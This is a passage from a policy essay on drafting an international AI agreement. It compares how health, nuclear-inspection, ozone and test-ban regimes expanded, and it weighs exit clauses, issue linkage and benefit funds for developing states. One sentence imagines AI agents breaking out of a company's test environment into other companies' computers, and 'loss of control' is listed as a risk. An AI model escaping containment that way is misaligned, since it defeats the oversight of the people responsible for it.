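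Amendments to these regulations don't need ratification. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains that an amendment binds every state that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. The separate Pandemic Agreement binds only the states that ratify it.

After COVID-19, governments submitted more than 300 proposals for amending the regulations. In June 2024 they adopted a much smaller set by consensus. These amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to have a national authority for the regulations. They also made equity and solidarity guiding principles and tasked the WHO with helping countries obtain vaccines and other health products.

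The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before its deadline. In a joint statement, the health secretary and the secretary of state called the terminology "vague and broad". They objected to the WHO's role in "equitable access" and feared responses that focused on "political issues like solidarity". They also said the amendments threatened Americans' speech and privacy, and the country's sovereign right to make health policy.

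Some of the American case was wrong. The accompanying press release, HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the WHO would be able to "order global lockdowns". Experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), from an American fact-checking project, called this "entirely untrue". But the complaint about equity had a basis, because governments had added fairness between rich and poor countries to rules about the spread of disease, although they heavily qualified the new duties.

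An AI agreement could easily expand to cover access to the technology too, since many governments already want access more than they want safety rules.

The United States had helped start the process by proposing a broad package of amendments in January 2022, and it joined the consensus in June 2024, before its government changed. A state that joins an agreement has to consider both what other members may add and what its own next government may think of the additions.

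Ten other states rejected the 2024 amendments by the deadline. Seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four rejections, from the United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy, seem to have been political.

New Zealand followed in March 2026, rejecting the new WHO pandemic rules. It had longer to object because it had earlier rejected an amendment that cut the objection period from 18 months to ten. McLennan (2026), in *NZ’s rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'*, points out that two ministers gave different reasons. The health minister said New Zealand had not completed its domestic procedures, while the foreign minister's party wanted health decisions to be made in Wellington rather than Geneva.

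The right to refuse worked, since all these states kept the older version of the rules. But silence counts as consent under this method, and a small health ministry may miss a deadline that a large one would notice. The seven procedural rejections also suggest that ten months is too short for some parliaments. That makes it difficult to shorten the procedure for AI, where a faster one would be most useful.

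### Nuclear inspections: a voluntary protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked the material governments declared.

In response, the agency's governing board decided that existing agreements already allowed some stronger methods, such as taking environmental samples at sites that inspectors could enter. This expanded the agreements through interpretation, since states had signed them before anyone used them that way. For wider powers, the agency wrote the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state may sign or refuse. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for undeclared activities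 as well as check declared ones.

IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with inspection agreements by June 2025. The other 47 had not brought it into force, almost three decades after the agency introduced it. Iran applied it provisionally until 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

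Governments disagree about how voluntary the protocol remains. The EU's diplomatic service calls the protocol and the basic agreement together "the current verification standard" (EEAS, 2026). Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the protocol a standard, while South Africa wants every state to join but accepts that the choice is voluntary. Some sellers have made the protocol a condition of trade. Australia, for instance, requires it of countries without nuclear weapons that want to buy its uranium.

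Countries with very little nuclear material could once sign a short protocol that suspended most inspections. The IAEA's board tightened the standard text in 2005, but states with the old version could keep it, and 13 still had it in June 2025. The IAEA now declines to draw any conclusion about whether these states' nuclear material is in peaceful use. They have broken no rule, but losing the agency's annual assurance to their neighbours puts a different kind of pressure on them.

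Interpretation is harder to follow than either of these. The IAEA has been changing how it plans inspections, by analysing how each country might make a bomb and how long that would take. It insists that the latest procedure changes nobody's rights or obligations. The effects so far support this, since the expected number of inspections and other field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all the countries concerned. Member states have still set limits. In a 2024 resolution, the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to get better at finding undeclared activities, but only within its legal responsibilities and "in accordance with safeguards agreements".

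### Ozone: an amendment for those who ratify

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate. In October 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to phase down HFCs as well. The ozone treaty became partly a climate treaty in order to limit chemicals whose use its earlier restrictions had increased.

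The Kigali Amendment binds only the states that ratify it. More than 160 have ratified it, including China and India in 2021 and the United States in 2022, after a Senate vote of 69 to 27. Later restrictions on trade with countries that stay out add some pressure, but the amendment is still the clearest example among the four regimes of an agreement growing by consent.

The protocol also has a faster procedure for chemicals it already covers. Members can speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds every member, including those that voted against it, though in practice they have always reached consensus. A government that joined therefore knew that other members could tighten its existing duties without its agreement, but could not extend them to new chemicals.

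### A treaty that hardly grew

The 1963 nuclear test ban still doesn't cover underground tests. An amendment needs the support of a majority of members, including the three original parties, the United States, Britain and Russia. Because each of the three can veto an amendment, the 1991 attempt to extend the ban to underground tests was hopeless. The treaty also has no secretariat that could develop a broader interpretation of it.

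| Regime | First subject | Later additions | Method | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Drug money | Terrorist finance, weapons finance, virtual assets | New recommendations from 40 members | Members; outsiders at a price |
| Health regulations | Six diseases | All serious health threats; equity | Amendments that bind unless a state objects | Every state, before a deadline |
| Nuclear inspections | Mainly declared material | Undeclared activities | A voluntary protocol and some reinterpretation | Every state could refuse the protocol, under some pressure |
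| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy ozone | HFCs | An amendment that states ratify | Every state |
| 1963 test ban | Tests in air, space and water | None | Amendment with three vetoes | Three states, on behalf of all |

States could usually refuse the additions, except for countries outside FATF, so the fear that an agreement will expand to cover new subjects by itself looks exaggerated. The fear that states will be pressured is better founded. The pressure came from banks, uranium sellers and the withdrawal of a clean report, and none of it depended on changing a treaty's text.

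Whether an agreement grows also seems to depend on what it restricts. FATF and the health regulations deal mainly with crime and disease, and they grew as governments found more crimes and diseases they wanted to stop. Treaties that limit their members' own weapons have grown much less. The protocol on blinding lasers still covers only those lasers, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Nuclear inspections did expand, but mostly in states that had already renounced nuclear weapons. This small sample suggests that an AI agreement against misuse is more likely to grow than one that limits the great powers' own laboratories.

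### Which locks would work?

A drafter who wants to reassure a suspicious government has several clauses to choose from.

A closed list of risks would confine the agreement to named dangers, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on vital systems and loss of control. It would rule out the open-ended search for other dangers that the EU's code for AI companies encourages. The weakness of a closed list is that it leaves out new dangers. The old International Health Regulations covered only listed diseases, so they did not cover SARS when it emerged.

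**Amendment only by consensus** protects each government from the others' decisions, but not from its own earlier ones, as the American reversal on the health amendments shows. It can also keep an agreement from being updated, and even a two-thirds requirement can do so if governments have to ratify the change. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its governing board. By June 2025, 68 of the 120 states needed had accepted it, according to IAEA (2025).

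Drafters could also deny the secretariat any power to interpret the agreement. This would reassure governments that distrust international officials, but it would have prevented little of the growth in the four regimes, because member states themselves widened FATF's standards, the health regulations and the ozone treaty. Without an official interpretation, each member also relies on its own, as Washington and Moscow did for years over what counted as radioactive debris.

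An **expiry date** requires members to consent again if they want an agreement to continue. This is a strong safeguard against expansion if the agreement ends unless every member acts, but a weak one if renewal becomes routine. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) worked under fixed-term mandates for thirty years, which governments renewed while adding subjects, before making the mandate open-ended in 2019. The opposite danger is that an agreement lapses. The New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and has now expired.

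None of these clauses would stop members from pressuring a state that refused an addition. The agreement could forbid members to withhold chips or market access for that reason, but a government can nearly always give another reason.

### Exit and the four-month notice

A right to leave is the most general protection, because it works against any kind of growth. Finke examined how eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements end, including arms treaties, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave.

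Countries must give three months' notice to withdraw from the Biological Weapons Convention, six months' notice for the 1991 START treaty and a year's notice for the Paris Agreement, whose members also had to wait three years before giving it. Finke recommends four months for a cap on training compute. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau require longer notice than that.

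Finke chose the period with outsiders' data centres in mind, not the addition of new subjects to the agreement. His withdrawal clause applies to "extraordinary events". In the arms treaties that use this phrase, the events must concern the treaty's subject and endanger the country's supreme interests. A government that objected to a new chapter on unemployment could hardly meet those conditions. If drafters want the right to leave to help keep the agreement narrow, they should give members a separate right to leave, or to keep the old text, whenever the others add a subject.

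Leaving the organisation that runs a set of rules may not free a state from those rules either. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and its departure took effect a year later, as The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026) reports. The health amendments would still have bound the United States if it had not rejected them separately.

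Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Finke would still prefer to omit the clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined. He points to the disputes over North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and America's from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Rivals could also rely less on a limit on AI training if members could leave easily.

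In the rest of his plan, he compares possible conditions for loosening the cap by four standards: how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. He gives the most weight to accuracy, then to sovereignty. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it would loosen the cap whether or not AI had become safe, and companies might spend the final year preparing to race. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

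Finke therefore combines them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

This protects members well against an organisation that tries to expand its own powers, since its proposals need their consent. But the conditions for lifting a limit on training would have to cover "catastrophic societal developments" as well as misuse and rogue AI, and Finke discusses job losses and national plans for coping with them. The limit could then stay in place until governments had satisfied one another about their labour markets. For a state that joined because the text left domestic policy alone, the exit clause would have widened the agreement's scope.

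### The price of a locked text

The strongest safeguards against expanding an agreement also make it the slowest to amend. The Kigali Amendment took more than two years from agreement to entry into force, not counting the years of negotiation before it. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations took over 15 months, under a procedure that governments had recently shortened.

These delays would be costly for AI. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, it would fall to about a tenth over the 26 months between agreement in Kigali and the amendment's entry into force:

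1 ÷ 3^(26/12) ≈ 0.09

If negotiators updated a training limit at that speed, it would allow models far more capable than they had intended. A closed list could fail more suddenly. Experts drawing one up in 2019 would probably have thought of autonomous weapons, but perhaps not of AI agents that break out of one company's test environment and into another company's computers.

The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest that an AI agreement should specify which kinds of risk it covers and require a formal amendment to add another, but let members change thresholds and other technical details by a quicker procedure. An amendment adding a new kind of risk would bind only the states that ratified it.

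For misuse rules, a state that disliked a new threshold could keep the old one, because its neighbours would still benefit from their own stricter policing. A limit on frontier training could not allow this, because China would not accept a lower ceiling if the United States could keep last year's. Each change would need the consent of every state with a frontier laboratory, and the same kind of veto kept the test ban unchanged for sixty years. The alternative is to agree in advance on a formula that lowers the ceiling automatically as training becomes more efficient. Governments would then have to accept at the start that the limit will tighten, without knowing how far.

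## Would adding benefits win more states than removing rules?

A narrow agreement that is hard to expand would reassure governments that fear new duties. But it would not attract governments that have no objection to the text and see nothing in it worth the effort of joining. Many developing countries may be in this position. They want computing power, trained staff and a share of the income from AI, and negotiators could try to win them over by including some of these in the agreement.

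Scholars call this strategy issue linkage. It combines separate issues in one agreement, so that a state's gain on one makes up for its loss on another.

### Why adding a subject can help

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-publicised linkages seemed to come from countries trying to extend their power in one field into others. They also argued, from the economics of exchange, that two countries with different priorities can both gain by linking issues if each gives way on the one it cares less about. For example, a state with frontier laboratories might care most about keeping models from terrorists, while a state without any might care most about getting chips.

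Adding a subject to a negotiation can create a zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that every party prefers to no deal. But Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that it can also shrink or destroy that zone, and that the same is true of removing a subject. The theory therefore doesn't favour broad agreements over narrow ones. The effect depends on which subject negotiators add or remove, and who cares about it.

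Koremenos and colleagues expect states to include more issues in an agreement when it has many members with different interests, when a few states get most of the gains while others bear the burdens, and when members have strong incentives to cheat. Linking issues discourages cheating because a state that breaks a rule on one issue could lose benefits on another. American politicians might like to tax European wine, but Europe could tax American beef in return. Similarly, a state might follow an AI rule it would rather break if breaking it meant losing its supply of chips. Koremenos and colleagues base these conjectures on earlier theory and do not formally derive them.

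Linkage can also reduce cooperation on the issue that is added. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, consider countries that negotiate over the environment and an economic issue together. In another version of the paper, they explain that linkage may persuade more countries to help with a problem that each would like to leave to others, but that fewer may then cooperate on the economic issue. If only members of an AI treaty could join a shared medical research project, the project would lose every country that refused the treaty.

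### The three-state example with a benefit

In the three-state example, the leading developer and its rival joined a treaty with misuse rules alone, but the developing state did not. Suppose negotiators add a benefit clause that raises the treaty's value to the developing state by 3 and lowers its value to each of the other two by 1.

| | Leading developer | Rival | Developing state |
|---|---|---|---|
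| Misuse rules | +4 | +4 | +1 |
| Benefit clause | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Fixed cost | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | +1 | +1 | +2 |

All three states now join. This treaty adds a benefit and still leaves out the content rules and training limits. If the content rules were put back, the leader would be at −5 and would stay out.

But both AI powers are worse off than under misuse rules alone, which gave each of them +2. They would pay for the clause only if the developing state's membership were worth more than 1 to each of them. It might be, because terrorists could run a stolen model in a country with weak policing. If each AI power gained 2 from better policing there, it would end up with +3, though it would still prefer that the other pay.

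A benefit clause helps much less if the treaty combines misuse rules with training limits. The leader is then at −5 and the rival at −2, so the leader would need more than 5 in benefits and the rival more than 2. The developing state has little to offer that is worth that much. The two powers would have to compensate each other, for instance through tariffs, which were part of the package they agreed in September 2026. Relaxing American chip controls might persuade the rival to join, but it would add to the leader's losses.

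### Evidence from military alliances

Testing whether linkage works is hard because failed negotiations leave no treaty for researchers to count. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined records of failed talks on European military alliances from 1860 to 1945 with a database of alliances that states did form. He then matched talks in which a state offered trade concessions with similar talks without such offers. The offers substantially increased the chance of an alliance. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

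That is a large effect, but only 12 of the 308 negotiations Poast found between 1815 and 1945 included an offer on trade. Historians may also not have recorded some offers made in failed talks. When Poast allowed for this, the effect was 23 points at most. A government may also make such offers mainly when it already expects to succeed, and matching can't fully correct for that.

Before 1860, when trade agreements were still uncommon in European diplomacy, trade offers seem to have made an alliance less likely. The sample is very small, but the contrast makes sense, since an inducement works only if the other side values it.

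The dissertation also examines whether states kept their promises to buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and are therefore risky to defend. Buffer states in alliances with trade provisions suffered fewer invasions, and their allies broke the terms less often. This supports the idea that linkage helps with enforcement, at least for alliances. Abandoning a buffer state is public, however, while a state that breaks a training limit may hope that nobody notices.

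### The nuclear bargain

Koremenos and colleagues treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology as a side payment to states that gave up the bomb. The treaty's promise to negotiate on disarmament, which has no deadline, has caused lasting resentment. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads since the Cold War, but each still has several thousand, and all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their forces. States without the weapons gave up their best means of pressure in 1995, when members agreed to make the original 25-year treaty permanent. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

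Nearly all members have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite slow disarmament, probably because they value the assurance that their neighbours won't build a bomb more than they resent the delay. A vague promise like the treaty's commitment to disarmament can help an AI agreement win signatures, but governments will remember it for decades if the powers that made it do not keep it.

The promise of technology had problems too. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology even though it was still not a member, so a state no longer had to join to get this benefit.

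### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol had a similar problem at the start, because China and India stayed out. Both expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay to fix a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years, but that was not enough to persuade these two to join.

In London in 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with up to 80 million more if China and India joined. Both did by 1992, and every UN member state has since joined. The protocol's later extension to HFCs used the same institutions.

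Members also stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and some of its customers. Because the money and the trade restrictions arrived at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Companies were also developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper.

The ozone bargain had two features that the nuclear one lacked. The amended protocol says that developing countries' ability to carry out their duties will depend on whether the money and technology arrive. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member without nuclear weapons has to keep its promise not to acquire them even if disarmament talks make no progress, unless it withdraws. The ozone fund also had a natural limit, because it covered only the extra cost of complying.

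An AI fund on this model would pay for people to write laws, screen users and report incidents. These costs have held back many countries under resolution 1540. In the three-state example, covering 1.5 of the developing state's fixed cost of 2 would leave it at +0.5, which is enough for it to join. This would be cheaper than the benefit clause worth +3, and it would pay for work the agreement needs. It would also fit Bernauer and colleagues' finding that environmental treaties offering assistance attract more ratifications.

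Even a small fund needs someone to run it, though. A committee of seven donor countries and seven recipients governs the ozone fund. The Trump administration might mind such a committee more than the expense, since it has rejected new global structures for AI and objected to language on equity in the health regulations.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which here means help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

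The result suggests that a catastrophe-only agreement would leave out what many governments most want, but it is weak evidence of what they would give in return. A reply from the OECD (2026) reproduces the question, which asked respondents to choose up to four themes from a list. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and nobody asked whether it would accept inspections in exchange for computing power. If the ranking counted every government equally, we can also learn little from it about the United States and China.

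Several non-governmental groups wanted both money and rules. PNAI (2026), a policy network of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, asked for developing countries to help set priorities and to get the finance to carry them out. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international digital rights alliance, wanted dedicated funds for capacity-building and ways to hold states and companies to their commitments. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for similar finance and for common guidelines on checking AI for harm to human rights.

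CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. This aim is understandable for a country that doesn't want to depend on foreign companies. But each country that learns to develop advanced AI is one more that a limit on frontier training has to cover.

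The UN may also provide the benefits separately from any safety agreement. Donmez (2026) reports that a proposed UN fund for AI would move to the General Assembly session beginning in September, and that the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, thought it too early to discuss figures. If the fund helps every developing country whether or not it accepts safety rules, the money gives none of them a reason to join an agreement.

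### What could negotiators offer?

| Offer | What a developing state would gain | Difficulty for an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced models | Immediate use in hospitals, schools and offices | More chances for misuse, and the supplier can cut access off |
| Computing power | A chance to train and run its own models | More chips for inspectors to track |
| Training for officials and researchers | People who can test models and report incidents | Slow, and less attractive to a government that wants an industry |

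Computing power is the easiest of these to reserve for members, because chips are physical goods and governments already control their export. Openly shared models are the hardest, because anyone can download them. Access to a company's closed model can be valuable, but a state could hardly rely on it after a US directive took some of Anthropic's models offline worldwide in 2026.

Governments also don't own most of what they would offer. CFG, a European think tank, points out that TSMC makes most of the advanced chips AI runs on, ASML alone supplies a machine needed to make them, and Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. A treaty could promise a poor country 10,000 chips, but someone would have to buy them from Nvidia while large companies want as many as they can get.

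Another idea is to share future profits. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* mentions a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to donate all profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. In a world economy of 111 trillion dollars, that is about 1.1 trillion dollars a year, far more than any company earns today. The Canadian proposal argues that people accept such promises more readily before the money exists. That is probably right, but a distant promise is worth little to a finance minister who needs money this year, and the history of nuclear disarmament gives governments reason to doubt it.

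The two AI powers can also offer benefits without a treaty. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries support an American "AI Opportunity" initiative, which promotes light regulation and partnerships among free-market economies. China is promoting its own organisation in Shanghai. In the three-state example, if the developing state could get 2.5 of its 3 points from either power without joining the treaty, the benefit clause would add only 0.5. The state's total from joining would then be 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it would stay out.

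### The objection from rights and equity

Some critics think the discussion of inducements misses the point, because a catastrophe-only agreement would ignore people AI already harms. At the opening of the Dialogue, Guterres spoke of sexual deepfakes that target women and girls, which would not meet a threshold of 50 deaths however many were made. He also spoke of children using AI before anyone knows what it does to them. According to Donmez, he complained that "we test every toy", yet AI had reached children without such checks.

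On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI and have its safety independently verified. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete* (2026) reports that he directed the call for common limits at governments that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains. He was also concerned about risks from increasingly powerful systems, so his request overlaps with what supporters of a narrow agreement want.

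The disagreement is mainly about which uses of AI an agreement should restrict. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for red lines around uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy and "societal well-being". An agreement limited to catastrophic risks would not cover most of those uses.

Critics also object that narrow agreements protect the countries and companies already in the lead. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for AI governance to rest on "common but differentiated responsibilities". In climate law, this means that all countries share a problem, but those with more responsibility for it and more money should do more. The forum also wants redress for what it considers the long-term harm to the Global South from extraction by the digital economy.

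The objection is strong against a cap on frontier training but weaker against a misuse rule. A pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus would probably do the most harm in countries with few hospitals, so those countries would benefit from a rule that prevented it, even if richer states wrote the rule.

Some demands made on rights grounds would also improve a narrow agreement. Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) asks for safety tests to report failure rates by language and gender, and warns against exporting weaker safeguards to poorer countries. Terrorists could exploit a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon in English but answers the same question in another language. Negotiators could require tests in many languages without adding any rule on rights or content.

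### Do separate agreements work?

Supporters of a catastrophe-only agreement reply that governments can deal with rights and fairness in separate agreements. They can point to the Council of Europe's convention, which governments wrote without waiting for a treaty on catastrophic risk. Baerbock similarly said in Geneva that countries needn't wait for all 193 UN members before protecting children.

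The UN's two main human rights treaties are a good test of this reply. The UN first planned a single treaty to turn the Universal Declaration into law, but in 1952 the General Assembly decided to write two, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. It adopted both in 1966, and more than 170 states have joined each. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China has ratified only the other.

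Splitting the subject probably produced more ratifications than a single treaty would have, but it also let each of those powers avoid the half it found harder to accept. Separate AI agreements would very likely have the same result. People whose government uses AI for mass surveillance would gain little from a rights treaty that their government had not joined, so separation is better for reaching agreement than for protecting the people the critics worry about.

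Signing a separate misuse agreement first would also weaken developing countries' bargaining power. If the AI powers badly need these countries to police misuse, the countries could demand rules on rights or a share of the benefits before they sign. Small foreign ministries would also have to pay the fixed cost of joining two agreements.

The Canadian framework convention is a compromise between a single bargain and several unrelated ones. States would first agree on shared aims, including the fair distribution of AI's benefits, and then write separate protocols on subjects such as public safety, access and benefit-sharing. The safety protocol would come first because the danger is urgent, and a core group of states could begin it. This order makes sense for safety, but developing countries could have safety duties while the protocol on benefits was still a draft.

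### When one dispute blocks everything

Developing countries could protect themselves by insisting that the rules and the benefits take effect together. Koremenos and colleagues explain that this is risky because negotiating more subjects takes longer, any party can hold up the whole agreement to get something extra, and failure on one subject can cause the others to fail.

This happened in world trade talks. The Doha Round, which began in 2001, followed the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. It broke down in 2008, largely over how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from import surges. In 2013 negotiators separated customs procedures, one of the less controversial subjects, from the rest and finished an agreement on them. India still delayed the agreement's formal adoption for several months in 2014 because of a dispute about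 food stocks.

The WHO's Pandemic Agreement has had a similar difficulty. Governments adopted the main text in May 2025 but decided not to open it for signature until they had also adopted an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. Developing countries had good reason to insist on this after waiting for vaccines during COVID-19. But it delayed rules that most governments already accepted until they could agree on the part that was hardest to negotiate.

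Chips could well be the hardest issue in AI negotiations. China might ask the United States to lift its export controls in return for joining, and the United States would almost certainly refuse, since it regards those controls as necessary to keep its lead. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which both governments would probably accept by itself, could then fail because of a trade dispute. A fund that pays only for carrying out the misuse rules would reduce this risk, because the two powers would have much less to fight over.
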